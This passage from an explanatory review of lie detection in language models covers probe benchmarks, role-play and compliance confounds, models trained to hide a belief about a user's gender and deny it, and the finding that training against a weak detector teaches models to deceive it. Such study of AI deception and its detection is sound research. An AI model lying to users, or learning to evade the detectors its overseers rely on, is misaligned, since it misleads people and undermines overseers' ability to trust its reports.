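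In the Anthropic study, Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without any retraining when the researchers asked it about lies. Cooney and colleagues compared 31 models instructed to lie and found that four kinds of detector worked better on the more capable ones. Both results fit the view that the gap shrinks as models improve. But the labels in the Anthropic study came from GPT-5, so part of the high score could reflect agreement between two language models about what counts as a lie.

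Lie detectors also raise more false alarms on data unlike their training data. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, set each detector to catch 90 percent of deceptive answers. A detector trained on the same kind of data as the test flagged 0.3 percent of a Llama model's honest answers, while one trained on simple true and false statements flagged 14 percent. For a Qwen model, the rate rose from 1.9 percent to between 43 and 67 percent.

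### The flat-earther test

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates falsehood from several things that usually accompany it. The researchers told three models to play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and someone who believes the Moon landing was faked. They then asked questions that the models answer correctly when not playing a part.

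In the first version of the test, true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the characters. A detector could get a perfect score just by recognising the instruction to play a character. In the second version, the researchers placed both true and false answers after the same instruction, so a detector could no longer use the instruction to tell them apart.

They also built tests in which the true answer lacks a feature that true answers usually have. In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes the next wrong answer more probable than the right one. In the compliance test, the user might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for five earlier detectors and a new one. A score below 0.5 means the detector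 tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the detector learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions (Apollo's recipe) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
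| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Four of the five earlier detectors score about equally well in the first column, and the fifth scores slightly lower. Their scores differ more in the second column, and all five fail in the last. Developers train models to be honest, so a model that lies is usually also disobeying. Von Klinski and colleagues think the detectors had learned to recognise disobedience, which would make disobedience a shortcut like the hospital token.

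The researchers trained the new detector partly on cases where the instructions demanded a wrong answer, so that obeying no longer went with telling the truth. They admit that its perfect scores on the last two tests are therefore unsurprising. The improvement with the same instruction is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. But other confusions probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" detector scored almost perfectly on the tests for likelihood and compliance but only 0.17 on the characters.

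More fundamentally, the flat-earther's answers may not be lies. An actor who says on stage that the Earth is flat isn't lying, and a user who asked the model to play that part isn't deceived. Von Klinski and colleagues count such answers as lies because they contradict what the model says in its ordinary role, and because a false claim can mislead a reader whatever its cause. That choice is reasonable for safety, but it means the best detector in the table finds falsehoods the model could have corrected, a wider category than lying.

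### Models trained to keep a secret

In most of these tests, the conversation gives the model an instruction or a motive to lie. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to lie without being told to. One believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks. The researchers discarded any answer from the trained models whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

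They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The median for Apollo's probe fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on these models. A "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the lies.

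The overall scores did not show why the probes failed, so Cooney and colleagues tested a model that had not been trained to lie. They instructed it to keep the same secret about gender. Apollo's probe still scored at chance, so it could not detect this kind of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its earlier decline came from training the model to lie.

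Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity that makes it hard to do better than this. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they know are lies, which requires them to have already detected what the model believes. Their test cases are therefore limited to lies that someone can detect in some other way. PolyScore's developers had the same problem when they used confessions as proof of guilt. Labels in this field can also be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues used a model to check one widely used set of supposed lies, its labels differed from the originals in 34 percent of cases.

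### Which controls would tell

Researchers need to test a detector on examples where lying is present without the features that accompanied it in training, or the reverse. A high score on new examples similar to the training ones can't show whether the detector has learned to detect lying or those features.

| What the detector may have learned | Examples that would tell |
|---|---|
| The instruction to deceive | Honest and deceptive answers after the same instruction |
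| Talk about deception | Honest confessions, or a news report about a fraud |
| Disobedience | True answers that break an instruction |
| One kind of lie | Kinds of lie that were not in the training data |
| Falsehood | Sincere mistakes, and fiction that deceives nobody |

Researchers increasingly use the fourth control. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on instructed lies about facts and tests them on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses test sets chosen to differ in what the lie is about and why the model tells it.

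Sincere mistakes deserve more attention because they separate a lie detector from a detector of falsehood. If a model wrongly believes that a city is in Spain and says so, only the detector of falsehood should fire. Von Klinski and colleagues removed every question that the models got wrong in their ordinary role, so their experiment can't distinguish the two kinds of detector. For people, the matching control is the innocent newspaper reader who truthfully denies the killing, and the concealed-information test often fails this control.

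### What a closer feature is worth

Measuring something closer to lying helps. The concealed-information test removes most of the risk to nervous innocent people, and its brain-wave version still caught over 80 percent of trained participants, while about half of the trained participants in the earlier polygraph experiment passed. In language models, a feature closer to lying may also be hard to change. The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that a model needs an internal record of the truth to keep a complicated deception consistent, and that suppressing such records tends to make the model less capable. This argument applies only if the probe has found the right record, and FAR.AI concedes that it may not have. FAR.AI's experiments suggest that training a model with an accurate detector tends to make it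 more honest, while training with a weak one tends to make it deceive in ways the detector misses.

Language models also avoid one limit of the polygraph, which can produce identical recordings for an honest suspect and a lying one. Researchers can read all the numbers that determine a model's answer, so whatever the model believes should leave some trace in them. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same kind of deception, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten kinds. Some of that success may come from other differences between the honest and deceptive answers in each set. Still, the problem seems to be more the difficulty of finding the right pattern than a lack of information.

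How good the stand-in has to be depends on what the detector is used for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several tools for auditing a model, and it can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general, because a person will investigate what it flags. Under the strong hope, a detector would support claims such as "there is less than a 5 percent chance that this model believes it has a certain hidden goal." They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach with present methods.
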